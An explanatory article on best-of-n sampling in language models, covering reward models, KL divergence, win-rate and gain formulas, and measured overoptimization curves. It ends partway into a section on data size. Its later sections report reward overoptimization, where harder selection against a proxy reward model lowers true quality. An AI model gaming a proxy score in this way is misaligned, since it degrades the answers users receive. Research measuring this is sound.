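# Returns to best-of-n sampling in language models as n grows

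## What best-of-n sampling is and how its gains are measured

Best-of-n sampling is a method for getting better answers from a language model without changing the model. The model writes n separate answers to the same prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the user receives only the answer with the highest rating. Engineers also call it reranking or rejection sampling. At n = 1, it is the same as ordinary use of the model. Each further sample requires another generation and another scoring, so the practical question is how much each one improves the answer, which depends a good deal on what counts as an improvement.

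### The procedure

For this purpose a language model is a rule that assigns each prompt a probability distribution over possible responses. Each run of the model draws one response from that distribution. Best-of-n sampling then goes as follows:

1. Fix a prompt.
2. Draw n answers to it from the same model, the base model. The draws are independent: the model has no access to its other attempts while it writes.
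3. Give each answer a score.
4. Return the answer with the highest score, and break ties at random.

The selector is whatever picks the winner. It can be a trained model, a suite of software tests, a vote among the answers or a person. Only the order of the scores matters, so any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the winner unchanged. Sriraman and Block (2026) give the example of multiplying every score by a positive constant in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

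An early and influential example is WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and write answers with references. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers to each question and kept the one that scored highest. They presented this as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which uses the scores to update the model's parameters. Best-of-n needs no further training but uses more computation on every question.

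Developers also use the generate-and-score step of best-of-n to make training data. They sample several answers per prompt, keep the best ones and fine-tune the model on those, as Lambert describes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He also notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques. Researchers often use best-of-n as a baseline for reinforcement learning, since both methods can be used to raise the same score.

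### Reward models, proxy reward and gold reward

For some prompts, a program can check the answer by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. A selector that judges correctness this way is called a verifier. A program usually can't check a summary or a piece of advice, so the standard selector for those is a reward model, which is trained on comparisons between answers to give any answer a numerical score.

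Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, set out the usual construction. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Engineers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters until the numbers fit the annotators' choices as well as possible. The fit relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

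P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to about 73% when the scores differ by 1, about 88% when they differ by 2, and about 95% when they differ by 3. Nakano and colleagues trained their reward models on this scale with around 16,000 comparisons, and counted a tie as half a preference for each side.

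The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score's absolute level has no meaning. Adding a constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better. Best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, but averaging scores over prompts requires a zero point. The natural choice is the base model's average score.

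A reward model estimates what people want, and its estimates contain errors. Most of the research therefore distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the score used to pick the winning answer, from the gold reward, which is the score used to represent true quality. The winner's average proxy reward cannot fall as n grows, because the largest of n + 1 draws is never smaller than the largest of the first n. It would rise even if the scores were random numbers unrelated to quality, so evidence of better answers has to come from a gold score that was not used to pick the winner.

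Human judgement is the obvious gold reward, but it is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human annotators with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They could then get the gold score of any winner at almost no cost, but "true quality" in such an experiment is another model's output. Nakano and colleagues evaluated winners with a second reward model trained on separate data. It predicted human preference well up to n = 64, though they expected it to become too optimistic at sufficiently large n. Even human preferences can fail to capture what one cares about, according to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of this setting.

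### Three measures of gain

With graded scores, the simplest measure is the rise in average gold reward. Since the units of a reward model are arbitrary, it helps to divide by the spread σ, the standard deviation of true quality among the base model's answers to one prompt:

gain = (average gold reward of the winner − average gold reward of a single sample) / σ

Best-of-n sampling can gain only from variation in scores among answers to the same prompt. Scores across a dataset also vary because some prompts are easier than others, but choosing among answers to one prompt can't exploit that variation.

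Dividing by σ makes experiments comparable but removes information about how large σ was. If the winner is 2σ above the average answer on the Bradley–Terry scale, annotators would prefer it to an average answer about 60% of the time when σ is 0.2 points, and 88% of the time when σ is 1 point. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) describes a training set for a recommender system, built by keeping the best of five reasoning traces for each user history. In three product domains, this selection raised the traces' predictive utility by 0.43 to 0.56 over a random pick, and it tended to help less where the five candidates were closer together.

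When answers are either right or wrong, the natural measure is the pass rate, the share of problems solved. The term covers two quantities that can differ widely. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The pass rate of the selected answer is the share for which the selector picks a correct one. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured both on 164 programming problems. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, it produced at least one working program for 77.5% of the problems. Selecting one of the 100 without running the tests, by highest average log-probability per token (roughly, how likely the model was to write that program), solved 44.5%, which missed most of the gain in coverage.

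An average pass rate doesn't show how success is distributed across problems. A model with a single-sample pass rate of 50% may always solve half the problems and never solve the others, in which case more samples don't help. Or it may solve every problem half the time, in which case ten samples per problem would almost always include a correct one.

The last measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the selected answer to a baseline, with a tie counting as half a win. When the baseline is a single sample from the same base model, 50% means no improvement. Sriraman and Block argue that the win rate is the more meaningful target for open-ended tasks because, if people only supply comparisons, it is unclear whether any true numerical reward exists beyond the ordering. This is a good argument within its limits, but the win rate doesn't measure how much better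 the selected answers are, so a method whose answers are always slightly better than the baseline scores 100%, the same as one whose answers are always vastly better.

Ties can make the win rate understate the gain. When answers are either right or wrong and a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 50% plus half the rise in the pass rate, so a rise from 40% to 100% correct gives a win rate of only 80%. The win rate also depends on the baseline. WebGPT's largest best-of-64 model won 68% of comparisons against the same model without selection, but 56% against human-written answers.

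### KL divergence

All three measures describe what selection achieves. Researchers often plot them against a measure of how much selection has taken place, and for that they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of selected answers, π, and the base model's distribution, π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over all possible answers y

The KL divergence can be estimated by drawing many answers from the selected distribution, calculating how many times likelier selection has made each one, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, bits.

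OpenAI gives the simple example of sampling until an answer falls into a chosen set, which each sample does with probability p. This makes every answer in the set 1/p times as likely as before, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is log(1/p). If p is 1/8, the divergence is 3 bits, or 2.08 nats. For best-of-n sampling without tied scores, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, regardless of the selector.

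KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved, which may have little to do with how much the outputs have improved. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a model raise the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour substantially. In their experiments, reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect. They conclude that KL divergence is useful for tracking a single method as optimization increases, but is poorly suited to comparing different methods.

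### A whole curve from one pool of samples

One way to measure the winner's average gold reward at every n up to 1,000 is to run best-of-n many times at each n, but a single run at n = 1,000 uses 1,000 answers and yields one number. Nakano and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer answers. For each prompt, they draw a single pool of N answers and average the winner's gold reward over every subset of size n. The answers are independent draws from one distribution, so each subset is a valid run of best-of-n, and the average is unbiased even though the subsets overlap.

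Nobody has to enumerate the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy score, from lowest to highest, and consider the answer at rank i. It wins in exactly those subsets that contain it together with n − 1 answers from the i − 1 below it. There are C(i−1, n−1) such subsets out of C(N, n) in all, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With g_i for the gold score at rank i, the estimate is:

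expected gold reward of best-of-n = Σ g_i · C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N

In a pool of four answers, the gold scores might be 1, 3, 4 and 2, listed from lowest to highest proxy score. The selector correctly ranks the worst answer last, but the answer it picks has a gold score of 2 and is only the third best.

| n | Weights, from lowest to highest proxy score | Expected gold reward | Same, if the gold score did the picking |
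|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 2.83 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 4 |

At n = 2 selection helps, mainly because the answer worth 1 can no longer be chosen. As n rises, the answer with the top proxy score, which is worth 2, is chosen more often, and at n = 4 the result is worse than a random pick. This is a small example of overoptimization, in which harder selection on the proxy reward lowers the gold reward. The last column shows that the pool of answers did not cause the decline.

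*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which applies the same method to image generators, adjusts for ties by giving every item in a tied group the group's average verdict. This has the same effect as breaking ties at random.

The estimator uses a pool of N answers efficiently, but it is undefined for n > N and becomes noisy well before n reaches N. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the corresponding weights for a training method and finds that they concentrate on roughly the top 1/n of the samples. By the same arithmetic, a pool of 1,000 answers carries about as much information on best-of-100 as 20 equally weighted answers would. At n = N, the estimate for each prompt depends on a single answer, so only averaging over many prompts reduces the noise. Neighbouring points on the curve also share most of their data, so the curve can look smooth even when the estimates are imprecise.

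Resampling the pool with replacement, the usual statistical remedy for a shortage of data, fails for maxima. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) explains that a resample as large as the pool has about a 63% chance of containing the pool's top answer, which is then always selected. The procedure therefore selects that answer at least 63% of the time, however rare such answers are in the model's real output.

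Coverage has an estimator of the same type. If c of the N answers in the pool are correct, the chance that a random subset of size k contains none of them is C(N−c, k)/C(N, k), and so:

pass@k = 1 − C(N−c, k) / C(N, k)

Chen and colleagues used this formula with N = 200 and k up to 100, and averaged the results over problems. They warn against estimating the result as 1 − (1 − c/N)^k, where c/N is the observed success rate, because this estimate is biased downward. With one correct answer in 200 and k = 100, the proper formula gives 50%, since half of all subsets of that size contain the correct answer, while the biased estimate gives 39%.

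When answers are either right or wrong, the two estimators give the same value if the gold score is also used to select the answer. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes this for pass@k and the average best reward of k samples. Pass@k is therefore the best-of-k result for a selector that always picks a correct answer when the samples include one.

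## The gain from a perfect selector

A perfect selector ranks answers in order of their true quality. No real selector does this, but assuming one makes it possible to calculate the gain from best-of-n sampling, which gives a benchmark for measured curves. The calculation depends mostly on where the selected answer ranks among all the answers the base model might have written.

### The winner's rank

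Suppose that no two answers tie, and give each answer a quantile u, the share of the base model's output that scores below it. An answer at u = 0.9 beats 90% of what the model writes for that prompt. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The winner's quantile is below u only if all n samples fall below u, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives:

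density of the winner's quantile = n·u^(n−1)

The quantile of a single sample has density 1 everywhere, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection changes the probability of an answer at quantile u. At n = 64, the very best answers become 64 times as likely, only about the top 6% become more likely, and answers of median quality almost never appear.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over winners, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the winners' average log u. That average is −1/n. The reason is that −log u exceeds t only when u is below e^−t, which for a winner has probability e^−nt, so −log u follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/n. Therefore:

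KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If a selector always returned an answer from the top 1/n of the model's output, the divergence would be log n. Best-of-n sometimes returns a lower-ranked answer, so its divergence is smaller, by almost one nat when n is large.

The win rate over a single sample follows from the same density. A winner at quantile u beats a fresh sample with probability u, so the win rate is the winner's average quantile:

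win rate = ∫ u · n·u^(n−1) du = n/(n + 1), integrated from 0 to 1

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives both formulas this way. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a shorter derivation of the win rate. The n samples and the fresh one make n + 1 draws, each equally likely to be the best, so the fresh sample wins with probability 1/(n + 1).

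### When the model can repeat an answer

The KL formula overestimates the divergence when a language model can write the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound, although many earlier papers used it as an exact value. Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n samples are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the probability of returning the good answer approaches 1, and the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 8 the true divergence is 0.67 nats, while the formula gives 1.20. At n = 64 the true divergence is 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The win rate also levels off, at 75%, because the fresh sample is good half the time and ties.

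The error is always an overestimate of the divergence. An answer with substantial probability covers an interval of quantiles, and its probability is multiplied by the average of n·u^(n−1) over that interval. Because x·log x is convex, this averaging can only lower the divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, reaches the same bound without assuming that every answer has a different score or that the number of possible answers is finite.

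Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two samples are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 64 is less than 0.01 nats. The formula fails when the model has a good chance of producing the best answer several times in n draws. If the best answer has probability ε under the base model, the true divergence can't exceed log(1/ε), but the formula's value keeps rising with n.

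The formula is nearly exact for an essay or a long piece of code, because almost every sample is a different text. It is less accurate for short factual answers. Using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula clearly overestimated the divergence once n reached about 20. Researchers who plot reward against the formula on such prompts therefore understate how much best-of-n achieves for a given divergence.

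### The square-root ceiling

The win rate depends only on ranks, but the rise in average reward also depends on how far apart the answers are. For normally distributed rewards, a short argument limits that rise in terms of the KL divergence. It starts from the entropy inequality, which holds for any distribution π over answers and any function f of the answer for which the averages are finite:

average of f under π ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + log(average of e^f under π₀)

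To prove it, we multiply each answer's probability under the base model by e^f and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. The right side minus the left side is the KL divergence of π from this new distribution, and a KL divergence is never negative.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, apply the inequality to f = t·(r − μ), where r is the reward, μ is its average under the base model and t is any positive number. If the rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives:

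rise in average reward ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t, so the smallest value of the right side is also a limit. The minimum is at t = √(2·KL)/σ, where the two terms are equal, and the result is:

rise in average reward ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

The proof holds regardless of how π was produced, so the ceiling applies to both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. Mroueh points out that no algorithm can exceed it. Aouad and colleagues also prove a separate limit, set by the amount of preference data used to train the reward model.

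Reweighting a normal distribution by e^(t·r) attains the ceiling. It produces another normal distribution with the same spread and a higher mean. Raising the mean by d standard deviations gives a KL divergence of d²/2 nats from the original distribution, so a shift of 1σ requires half a nat, 2σ requires 2 nats and 3σ requires 4.5. The shift therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

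### Values for normal rewards

The average reward of the best-of-n winner is E_n standard deviations above the base model's average, where E_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. E_n is the average of the normal quantile function under the density n·u^(n−1). It is exactly 1/√π for n = 2, and for larger n it is simplest to compute by numerical integration.

| n | KL (nats) | KL (bits) | Win rate | E_n | Ceiling √(2·KL) | E_n/√KL |
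|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.279 | 66.7% | 0.564 | 0.622 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.918 | 80.0% | 1.029 | 1.128 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 1.204 | 1.738 | 88.9% | 1.424 | 1.552 | 1.30 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 2.647 | 94.1% | 1.766 | 1.916 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 3.175 | 4.580 | 98.5% | 2.344 | 2.520 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 8.525 | 99.9% | 3.241 | 3.438 | 1.33 |

The last column hardly changes. At every n in the table, 1.31·√KL is within about 2% of E_n, a difference too small for most experiments to detect. This is why measured gains look proportional to the square root of the KL divergence even at small n. The usual textbook approximation for the expected maximum, √(2·log n), is much less accurate at small n. At n = 2 it gives 1.18, more than twice the true value. Subtracting (n − 1)/n from log n removes most of that error.

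These gains flatten quickly when plotted against the number of samples. The first doubling, from one sample to two, adds 0.56σ, and the next three add 0.47σ, 0.39σ and 0.34σ. Getting twice the gain of best-of-8 takes more than 200 samples. The win rate flattens even sooner. From n = 64 to n = 1,000, it rises by only 1.4 percentage points, while the average reward rises by another 0.9σ.

If rewards are normal for every prompt but σ differs between prompts, the average rise over a dataset is E_n times the average σ.

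### Other reward distributions

The density n·u^(n−1) applies to any distribution of rewards, and the gain also has a simple formula when rewards are uniform or exponential. If rewards are uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, the gain is √3·(n − 1)/(n + 1) standard deviations. If they are exponential, which gives them a longer upper tail than the normal, the gain is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n standard deviations.

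| n | Uniform | Normal | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.72 |
| 64 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 3.74 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 |

With uniform rewards, the best sample soon comes close to the maximum reward, and the gain can never exceed √3σ, or about 1.73σ. With exponential rewards, the gain grows like log n, so each doubling of n adds about 0.69σ once n is large. At that point this gain is approximately (KL + 0.58)σ, which is linear in the KL divergence.

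At n = 2 the three distributions are nearly indistinguishable. Slightly reweighting the answers raises the average reward in proportion to the size of the change and the KL divergence in proportion to its square. Under weak selection, the gain in average reward is therefore proportional to the square root of the KL divergence for almost any reward distribution, so the upper tail is hard to infer from the curve except at larger n.

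Exponential rewards exceed the ceiling σ√(2·KL) from n = 5 on. The proof of the ceiling doesn't apply to them because it assumes sub-Gaussian rewards, meaning that the average of e^(t·(r−μ)) is no larger than it is for a normal distribution. Mroueh proves the ceiling for all sub-Gaussian rewards, and for a class with heavier tails he proves a limit with an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. He concludes that exceeding the square-root limit requires a base model whose rewards have a heavier upper tail.

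The σ in the sub-Gaussian condition can also be larger than the standard deviation. It is much larger when answers are either right or wrong and right ones are rare, and the gain can then be well above √(2·KL) standard deviations.

A weaker limit holds for every distribution with a finite standard deviation. The rise in average reward is the covariance between an answer's reward and its factor n·u^(n−1), and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The factor's standard deviation is (n − 1)/√(2n − 1), so the gain is at most 0.58σ at n = 2, 1.81σ at n = 8 and 5.59σ at n = 64. A claim that perfect selection between two samples improved quality by a full standard deviation must therefore be wrong.

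### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

No method can achieve a much higher win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. Gui and colleagues show that the highest possible win rate at a given divergence comes from reweighting answers by e^(c·u), where the constant c sets the strength of selection. Best-of-n reweights by u^(n−1), which has a very similar effect. The difference in win rate is largest at n = 2, where their formulas give 67.6% for the optimum and 66.7% for best-of-n. At n = 8 it is less than 0.1 percentage points.

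The optimal way to raise average reward is to reweight outputs by e^(β·r), where r is the reward and β is a constant. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target distribution. The optimal weights depend on the size of the rewards, while best-of-n uses only their order, so its shortfall depends on how the rewards are distributed. With normal rewards, best-of-n achieves 91% of the largest possible gain (the ratio of E_n to the ceiling) at n = 2 and 94% at n = 1,000. At n = 8, it achieves 99.8% for uniform rewards, 92% for normal rewards and 70% for exponential ones.

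Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, identify the one continuous case in which best-of-n is exactly optimal. The weight u^(n−1) equals e^((n−1)·log u), so it matches the optimal weight when the reward is a linear function of log u. Such rewards have a fixed maximum, and the distance below it follows an exponential distribution. Best-of-n therefore suits tasks where many answers are close to the best possible and a few are very bad, and it is less efficient when a few answers are far better than the rest.

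*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a small example of the unfavourable case. A model gives three answers with probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. At n = 4, best-of-n raises the average reward by 0.15, whereas the optimal distribution with the same KL divergence raises it by 0.23. Best-of-4 mostly replaces the bad answer with the mediocre one, because it can't account for the third answer being five times as good as the second. In this example, best-of-n doesn't come close to the optimum until n is around 50.

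*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes choosing among the n samples at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ), where r is a sample's reward and λ is a temperature. As n grows, the output distribution approaches the optimal one for that temperature, and the divergence between them shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. This bound is 0.02 nats with λ = 0.5 and 64 samples. With λ = 0.1, which favors high-reward samples much more strongly, getting the same bound would take about 255,000 samples.

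Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, instead randomize the number of samples. They draw a number from a Poisson distribution, add one, and run best-of-n with that many samples. When rewards are uniformly distributed, this method's KL divergence exceeds the minimum for the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar study long answers, modelling each as a chain of tokens that depend on a limited stretch of preceding text, with a reward that sums over neighbouring positions. As the answer gets longer, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimal distribution goes to zero, but only if the number of samples grows exponentially with length. For a 100-token answer and a budget of 0.1 nats per token, n would be about 22,000, so the theorem has little bearing on best-of-16.

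These comparisons all hold the KL divergence fixed, but someone who pays for samples may care more about the gain for a given amount of computation. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a method that keeps sampling until an answer reaches a set score. If one answer in eight reaches that score, the method uses eight samples on average and wins 93.75% of comparisons with a single sample, while best-of-8 wins 88.9%. Best-of-15 also wins 93.75% and has a lower KL divergence than the method (1.77 nats against 2.08), but it needs almost twice as many samples.

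## Measured reward as n grows

With a perfect selector, the gain from best-of-n sampling never falls as n grows, and for normally distributed rewards it is almost proportional to √KL. In practice, the selector is often a reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons. The true quality of the selected response then rises more slowly, levels off and often declines. Gao and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of this curve in 2022, and later studies have used their design, their equation or both.

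### The original experiment

The answers came from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions using human-written examples. The 6-billion-parameter gold model was a reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. In each of the 100,000 pairs, the answer with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred, however small the difference. Gao and colleagues trained the proxies on 90,000 of these labels and tested them on the other 10,000. They also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters but left them out because they did little better than guessing.

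The researchers shifted the scores so that the base model's average was zero, and rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation above the base model's average.

### The fitted curve

The average gold reward followed a simple equation:

R(d) = d·(α − β·d), where d = √KL

For best-of-n, d depends only on n, while α and β differ between proxies. α is the initial slope, where selection is weak, and β determines how quickly the returns shrink. For comparison, a perfect selector would have an α of about 1.31 and a β close to zero if rewards were normally distributed and measured in units of σ.

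Gao and colleagues chose this equation after seeing results up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The equation still predicted the gold reward well when they then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. This is better evidence than fitting the equation after seeing all the results, because an equation with two free coefficients can match many smooth curves. But the test extends the range only modestly, since going from 1,000 to 60,000 samples raises d only from 2.4 to 3.2.

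The proxy reward was harder to model. It looks nearly linear in d, but it bends slightly at low KL, and linear fits predicted it poorly.

The equation describes an average over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can look very different. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, the winners were as follows:

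| n | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score goes up, down and up again as single answers take the lead. The smooth rise and fall appears only after averaging.

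### Where the curve peaks

The slope of R(d) is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). Putting this value back into the equation gives the height of the peak:

peak position: d = α/(2β)

peak gold reward: α²/(4β)

The gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of α²/(4β²). Unless n is very small, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so the peak falls near n = e^(1 + α²/(4β²)). The gold reward returns to the base model's average at d = α/β, where d is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

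If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 (values invented for easy arithmetic), reward peaks at 0.8 when d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 39% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 64% |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 74% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.72 | 90% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.79 | 99% |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 100% |
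| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 66% |

About 6 samples give 75% of the largest possible gain because, for any positive α and β, the curve reaches 75% of its peak height at half the distance to the peak, which takes only a quarter of the KL divergence. Most of the samples needed to reach the peak go toward the remaining 25% of the gain.

The curve is also very flat near its peak when plotted against n. In this example, any n from 30 to 1,000 gives at least 95% of the peak gain. This flatness makes the peak's exact position hard to measure, and the position is also very sensitive to the coefficients. If β were 0.18 instead of 0.2, the peak would move from 147 samples to about 380, but a developer who kept using 147 would lose only 1% of the gain.

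The equation has a peak whenever α and β are positive, but an imperfect reward model doesn't have to produce one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Its scores are all wrong, but it ranks the answers correctly, so increasing n can't lower the average true reward.

The equation also can't hold for arbitrarily large n, because it implies that the gold reward eventually falls without limit. A model that writes answers of limited length has a finite number of possible answers, so the gold reward can't fall below that of the worst one. The measurements support the parabola up to about 10 nats.

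### Proxy size, training data and base model

Larger proxies produced higher gold rewards, which peaked at larger n. The coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly linearly with the logarithm of its parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak's height from the proxy's size. Changing β affects the number of useful samples much more than it affects the reward. In the example above, halving β doubles the height of the peak but moves it from 147 samples to about 24 million.

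Training the proxies on more data also raised the gold reward and reduced its later decline, although the coefficients varied less regularly with data size than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, and selecting with them added almost nothing to the gold reward.

The researchers checked whether the small datasets had provided too few training steps. They measured log loss on held-out comparisons, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, and four passes gave 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The four passes also left the gold reward unchanged, so the proxies needed more distinct comparisons.

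Larger proxies did not need substantially less data to get past the 2,000-comparison threshold. Gao and colleagues caution that this contradicts some of their internal results and may be a quirk of the setup. They also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would be equally robust to selection, whatever their combination of size and data, but found only weak evidence for this. If it is true, a developer could compare reward models by held-out loss without running best-of-n at large n.

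The researchers tested the effect of base model size by comparing the 1.2-billion-parameter model with one of 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from selection. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, which for best-of-n means almost the same number of samples. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly identical. A 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. In these runs, the point at which further sampling became harmful therefore depended mainly on the reward model rather than the size of the base model. Two base models are too few to establish a trend, and both are small by current standards.

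### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also used the proxies for reinforcement learning. The gold reward again rose and then fell, but a different equation fitted it:

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Plotting best-of-n and reinforcement learning against KL divergence unfairly favours best-of-n, because the two methods accumulate divergence at different rates. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning slightly changes the model produced by the previous step, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

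Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can reach very different KL divergences from the initial model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, which gives 8.4 nats. Their plots for reinforcement learning extend to 150 nats, which best-of-n would need more than 10^65 samples to reach.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look much more similar when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward than when they are compared at equal KL divergence, where best-of-n looks far more efficient. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to produce the same gold reward as best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward.

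The difference between the two equations is probably less important than it looks. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward, and found the same rise and fall. The reinforcement learning equation fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d, the type of curve used for best-of-n, had a similar error, so results of this kind can show that a curve has a peak without showing which formula describes it.

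### Repeating the experiment with open models

Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Their base model had 1.4 billion parameters, and their proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold reward model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors, which explains why few experiments use a much larger n.

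In the original experiment, the labels always matched the gold model's preference. Human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, so Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels reversed. When they selected answers by the average score of five reward models, the gold reward eventually declined as n grew with the noisy labels, but not with the clean ones.

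*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports a smaller test with proxies trained on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons. Their average rank correlations with the gold model were 0.19, 0.33 and 0.36, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even with these weak proxies, best-of-n raised the gold reward up to some number of samples, after which it fell. This suggests that the threshold of 2,000 comparisons in the original experiment does not hold generally.

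### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues looked for the missing rule for data size, using much larger models. Their gold reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, has 70 billion parameters. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the answers. The prompts were real requests from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, and about a third concerned coding.

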